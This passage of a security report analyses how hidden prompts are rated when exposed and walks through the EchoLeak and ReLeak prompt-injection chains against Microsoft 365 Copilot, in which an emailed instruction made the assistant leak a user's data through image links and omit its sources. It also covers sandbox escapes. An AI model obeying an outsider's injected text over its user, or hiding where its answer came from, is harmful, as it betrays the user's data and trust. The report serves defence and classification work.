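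The 2026 edition renamed the entry "hidden context exposure". According to Invicti, the entry now also covers tool definitions, retrieved policy text and the rest of the hidden context. The change makes sense because the model processes all of this text in the same way. It can reveal a password in a tool's description as easily as one in the system prompt, but a developer who checked only for "system prompt leakage" might miss the former.

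Severity under the new entry ranges from informational to critical. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* rates exposure as informational if the hidden text contains no secrets or security logic. It rates exposure as critical if the text contains credentials, or if the application relies on secrecy to decide who may do what, and disclosure leads to large-scale data theft or greater privileges in a connected system. Invicti adds that critical cases can end with an attacker running code.

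A leak's rating on this scale depends on what the text contains and how the application is designed. The same leaked paragraph could be harmless in one product and critical in another, so an assessor has to examine the product's access checks before rating the leak. The scale is less suited to Lilli, where the prompts could be changed as well as read, and the ability to change them was probably more dangerous.

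### What four kinds of content give an attacker

Suppose a stranger obtains the entire hidden context of Dana's assistant, which contains the four items below. The severity ratings are estimates, since ratings on OWASP's scale depend on the rest of the application.

| Content | Example | What the stranger gains | Likely severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone rule | Keep replies short and polite | Almost nothing | Informational |
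| Business rule | Orders above £5,000 need a manager's approval | A limit to stay below, or a condition to claim falsely | Low if code enforces the rule, up to critical if only the model does |
| Tool definition | The name and fields of `send_message` | A specific action to aim an injection at | Low to medium, depending on the tool's own checks |
| Password | The mail server's login details | Access to the mail server without using the assistant | Critical |

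Exposed business rules are the hardest to rate. In one of OWASP's examples, a banking chatbot's prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and knowing this lets attackers exceed the limit. That follows only if the bank's payment system doesn't enforce the limit itself. If it does, the attacker has learned only a rule that the bank could publish in its terms and conditions. In a more worrying example from SecureFlag, a support chatbot's prompt reveals the internal label for premium customers, and an attacker uses the label to get premium service. Even there, the underlying fault is that the application accepts a label from a conversation instead of looking up the customer's account.

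Tool definitions can help an attacker even when they contain no secrets. If a definition includes a setting that skips human approval, like the one in Strands Agents Tools, an attacker who reads it knows which setting to change through prompt injection. SecureFlag advises developers to keep access requirements out of tool descriptions, but removing the dangerous setting is better than hiding it.

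A password differs from the other three because it works without the model. The stranger could log in to the mail server directly, so none of the assistant's guardrails would apply. Deleting the password from the prompt afterwards would not help, because the stranger would still have a copy. The company would have to change the password and store the new one where only the tool's code can read it.

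### Publishing the prompt

Some developers make their prompts public, so an attacker gains nothing by extracting them. A version of Claude 3's prompt was public by March 2024, and xAI has released Grok's on GitHub. Zheng and colleagues checked their work against xAI's release, and the text they extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the official version. They describe Grok's openness as a deliberate design choice, not a vulnerability.

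Publishing system prompts also benefits the public. Virginia's allegation about Grok's instruction to "assume good intent" concerns a specific sentence that outsiders can read and debate. If the prompt had been hidden, they would have had to infer the rule from the chatbot's behaviour or rely on a leaked version that might be inaccurate.

The practice supports the argument that exposure matters only if a developer has put a secret or a security control in the prompt. The first of two reasonable objections is commercial. Zhang and colleagues observe that people buy and sell prompts, and that the prompt is the main thing distinguishing many products from a publicly available model. A competitor who gets the prompt can imitate the product, which is a real loss for a small company, although it doesn't harm the company's users.

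The second objection is that a prompt can reveal how to get past a guardrail. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that provides more detail once a conversation seems educational. An attacker who reads that rule knows to make the conversation look educational. But OWASP's point about trial and error also applies here, so secrecy mostly just delays the attacker. Nobody has measured the delay in a well-controlled test. On the present evidence, the argument seems right for most security purposes, provided that "control" includes any refusal rule that would fail once people knew its exact terms.

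The developer can publish only the fixed part of the hidden context. The mail and files that Dana's assistant retrieves are also confidential, and the developer can't keep them out of the context window because the assistant has to read them to do its job.

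## Several weaknesses in one attack: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The mail and files that an assistant retrieves are usually worth far more to an attacker than its instructions. On June 11, 2025, the security start-up Aim Security disclosed that a stranger could have stolen such material from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email, which the recipient didn't have to open. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, which Aim Security named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

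Copilot's defences against this kind of attack included a classifier for prompt injections, a filter for links and a browser policy that restricted the sources of images. Each had a different fault, and the attack depended on all three.

### From the email to the attacker's server

Suppose Dana's company was using Copilot in early 2025 and a stranger sent her an email containing a prompt injection. Microsoft's classifier should have stopped the injection before it reached the model, but it let the email through. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the report from the team that found the vulnerability, explains that a reader could easily take the email's instructions as meant for a person. Business emails are full of requests, so a classifier can't treat every request as an attack. Ravia adds that good collections of real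 injections for training classifiers are scarce.

Nothing more happened until Dana asked Copilot a question. Copilot then searched her mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant text. It did not separate outside mail from internal documents, so the stranger's email could be among the results. Aim Security's test email came up for questions on several topics.

The context window now contained the stranger's instructions next to the company's documents. The model followed the instructions, a failure that role confusion may help explain. It picked out sensitive information. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the model put the information in its answer to Dana, inside a web address that led to the attacker's server.

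Copilot's output filter removed links to outside websites, but it missed some forms of link that the chat page could display. The browser policy allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. Dana's browser requested an image from the Teams service, which passed the request, with the stolen data in the address, to the attacker's server.

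Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, but the email's instructions also stopped it from doing so. At most, Dana would have seen what looked like a broken image.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, assigns the steps of the attack to five classes from OWASP's 2023 list. In the table below, the third column gives the closest class by root cause, and the last column gives the case study's class.

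| Link in the chain | Boundary that failed | Closest class | Reddy and Gujral's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email passes the classifier | Between outside text and the model | Guardrail bypass | Prompt injection |
| The search retrieves the email | Between outside mail and internal documents | Access control around the model | Excessive agency |
| The model obeys the email | Between Dana's instructions and a stranger's | Identity and access control inside the model | No separate step |
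| The link stays in the answer | Between the model's output and the chat page | Content-filter gap | Insecure output handling |
| The browser requests the image | Between the chat page and the internet | Improper output handling | Sensitive information disclosure |
| The Teams service forwards the request | Between approved and unapproved domains | Access control around the model | Insecure output handling and sensitive information disclosure |
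| The answer omits the email as a source | Between outside influence and what Dana can check | Guardrail bypass | Overreliance |

The second row is debatable. Copilot is meant to search mail, so it is hard to call the search excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Reddy and Gujral argue that mixing a stranger's text with internal documents violates least privilege, since many questions about internal matters don't require any outside mail. The entry for vector and embedding weaknesses in OWASP's 2025 edition, which covers faults in retrieval, probably fits better.

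### Why no click was needed

In the researchers' first version of the attack, the victim had to click a link in Copilot's answer. Using an image made the click unnecessary. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, so it sent the data out while Dana was reading the answer.

EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack, but it still seems to have depended on Dana using Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans a user's mail in the background. But Ravia describes Copilot retrieving the email when the user asks a question, as do Reddy and Gujral, and this matches Microsoft's account of how Copilot prepares a prompt. An employee who never used Copilot was therefore probably safe, but the attack needed only ordinary use of the product.

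### Copilot as a confused deputy

The stranger had no account at Dana's company and could not ask Copilot a question, but Copilot worked with Dana's access rights. As in the supplier and price list example, every permission check gave the correct result, yet none tested whether Dana had given the instruction to send the material away.

Ravia compares this to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights even when someone with fewer rights starts it. The Teams service was arguably a second confused deputy. The browser policy allowed requests to the service because it was part of Microsoft, and the service then forwarded them to an address the policy would have blocked.

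The attack could take anything in the context window, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had fetched. It was limited to data Dana had permission to see, and her questions affected how much of that data was in the context window at a given moment. A payroll clerk asking about salaries would have exposed more than Dana asking about paper. Narrower file permissions would have reduced the damage but not prevented the attack.

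### What Microsoft said about customers

Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the flaw "before our customers were impacted" and that customers did not need to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft also ruled out exploitation in the wild in its disclosure. CISA recorded no exploitation either. Microsoft runs the service, so it was in the best position to look for misuse. But it did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it had checked, and a victim would have had little to report.

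The repair took about five months. Aim Security contacted Microsoft after finding the flaw in January, and Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that this was very slow, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them.

Aim Security gave conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the finders' knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page, mentions that organizations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting should have stopped this attack chain, because the email would never have reached the model. The page also mentions data loss prevention labels, which would have protected only the documents that carried them.

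### The lethal trifecta

EchoLeak is a clear example of Willison's lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A developer can check for the trifecta without predicting the wording of an attack, by listing what the system can read, who can put text in front of it and where its output can go. It is easy to overlook some of these destinations, since loading an image or offering a link is enough to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025.

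Removing any one of the three would have stopped EchoLeak, but at very different costs.

To keep out **untrusted content**, Copilot would have to ignore mail from outside the company. Dana could still ask about internal policies and past invoices, but not about the supplier's latest quote. Reddy and Gujral suggest a compromise in which Copilot uses internal sources by default, includes outside ones only when the user explicitly asks, and avoids mixing the two in one answer. Dana could then get a summary of the quote, but she would have to compare it with last year's prices herself. This protection is still incomplete, because a colleague can unknowingly save an outsider's document in a shared folder.

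Without access to **private data**, Copilot would have nothing worth stealing, but it would be a general chatbot without access to company information, and few businesses would pay for that. A company could instead block access to only its most sensitive documents, losing Copilot's help with those and accepting some risk to the rest.

Removing the **way out** would have sacrificed the least functionality here. Copilot could have shown outside web addresses as plain text and loaded no images from them, and Dana would have lost some convenient links and pictures. An assistant that has to send email, browse the web or run code that uses online services would lose much more. This fix would also leave the model open to manipulation. A hidden instruction could still make Copilot give Dana the wrong bank details for a supplier, and she might send the payment herself.

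According to Willison, vendors usually respond to such reports by blocking the route through which data can leave. That makes sense as an urgent repair, since it disrupts users little and ordinary code can enforce it. He is much more sceptical of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences in a table, but they ran no experiments, so the table's ticks and crosses are predictions. They expect that strict limits on outgoing requests would stop the leak and that defaulting to internal sources would not. The second prediction conflicts with their own text, where they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, because an email that the model never receives can't direct its answer.

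CaMeL lets a system keep all three capabilities while tracking where each piece of data came from. To stop EchoLeak, CaMeL's policies would have to treat loading an image as an action that can send data, like a call to `send_message`.

### ReLeak: three new ways out in 2026

The same research team, which had moved to Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security, studied Copilot again in 2026. On December 3, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click attack chains that began with an email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers used AI agents to generate and test the malicious prompts.

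The chains shared one underlying weakness, Copilot's failure to separate untrusted content from legitimate instructions. They differed in how the data left:

| Way out | What carried the data | CVE number | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | Microsoft's Bing service fetched the address | CVE-2026-124115 | November 15 |
| Document created by Copilot | A Microsoft background service opened a link in the file | CVE-2026-124132 | November 11 |
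| Code run by Copilot | The code contacted an outside server directly | CVE-2026-78501 | September 17 |

Cato knew of no affected customers. The second route could work after the conversation had ended, according to Punto Informatico's Italian article *ReLeak*. The third route bypassed the isolation of Copilot's sandbox, the restricted environment where it runs code. Microsoft had stated in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

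Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began to strip more kinds of links and embedded images from outside content, and that it reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications. Microsoft also fixed the ReLeak flaws faster than it had fixed EchoLeak. The researchers reported the ReLeak flaws between July 29 and August 20, and each fix took between four weeks and three and a half months.

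TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes Cato's finding that Copilot refused a direct malicious instruction but followed a disguised one. This suggests that its defences could detect an obvious attack but couldn't enforce a rule about who may give instructions. Ravia's report shows that the restriction on image sources was already in place at the time of EchoLeak, and that the attack went through an approved Microsoft service. TechRadar implies that Microsoft introduced the restriction afterwards. The first ReLeak chain also went through an approved Microsoft service, but a different one.

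Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress. Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but three working attack chains are good evidence that the pattern persists. By then, Copilot could also create documents and run code. Both features are useful, but each gave the attacker another way to get data out that Microsoft had to block.

### One attack, several classes

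The EchoLeak record shows how much a vulnerability's label can depend on who assigns it. Microsoft described the flaw as "Ai command injection" and filed it under CWE-77, command injection. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the label changed in February 2026 to CWE-74, a broader injection category. Neither is CWE-1427, MITRE's entry for prompt injection, so anyone who counts prompt injections by CWE-1427 will miss EchoLeak, one of the best-known examples.

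Another problem is that some OWASP numbers mean different things in different editions. Ravia connects the chain to LLM01, LLM02 and LLM04 without naming an edition, and prefers LLM01, prompt injection. LLM02 is insecure output handling in the 2023 edition, which Reddy and Gujral use, but sensitive information disclosure in the 2025 edition. Ravia probably meant the 2025 edition, where LLM04 is data and model poisoning, because LLM04 in the 2023 edition is model denial of service, which has nothing to do with EchoLeak.

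Severity depends on a similar judgement. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives Microsoft's score of 9.3 and a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Both put ease of exploitation at 3.9. Microsoft put the impact at 4.7 and judged that the flaw affected resources beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary, for which CVSS 3.1 multiplies the total by 1.08. The NVD put the impact at 3.6 and saw no crossing of that boundary:

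$$1.08 \times (4.7 + 3.9) \approx 9.3 \qquad\qquad 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5$$

Microsoft's judgement seems closer to what happened, since text in one email ended up controlling the use of documents stored elsewhere.

Two other Copilot disclosures from 2026 received still different labels. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that combined a prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws and needed only one click to steal emails and files. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) files SearchLeak under CWE-77. HeadTopics' Japanese article *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* covers ChatMate, in which instructions hidden in an uploaded document led Copilot to break out of its code sandbox. ChatMate's CVE number belongs to a path traversal flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud platform.

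| Disclosure | CVE numbers | What the numbers cover |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 1 | The whole chain, as injection |
| SearchLeak | 1 | The whole chain, as command injection |
| ChatMate | 1 | The path traversal that opened the sandbox |
| ReLeak | 3 | One number for each way out |

Classifying each attack by its first step would give four prompt injections here, while counting CVE numbers would give six vulnerabilities, at least one of which looks like an ordinary software flaw unrelated to AI. These cases support the suspicion that poor labelling helped push prompt injection out of the top ten in OWASP's incident data, but four disclosures about one product can't show how large the effect is.

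Ravia proposes a more specific class, "LLM scope violation", for attacks in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that programmers developed a specific defence against stack overflows only after distinguishing them from other buffer overflows, a broad family of memory errors. Willison (2025) says the pattern is not new, because models have never been able to take the source of text properly into account. He is right about the cause, but Ravia's term could still be useful for repairs because it points to the rule that outside text must not decide what happens to internal data, which code can help enforce.

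A common test for a cause is whether the attack would have failed without it. Nearly every weakness in EchoLeak passes, so the test doesn't single one out, and the best choice depends on the purpose. A team that has to stop the leak today should look at the output filter and the approved domains, while a team that wants to predict the next leak should look at how the model handles outside text. ReLeak supports this, because the routes for getting data out had changed but the weakness in handling outside text had not.

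A CVE record can list more than one weakness, though Microsoft listed only one for EchoLeak. Recording a class for every link in the attack, and marking the links that the vendor repaired, would preserve more information. The class totals would then exceed the number of incidents, since EchoLeak alone would add one to each of five classes under Reddy and Gujral's classification.
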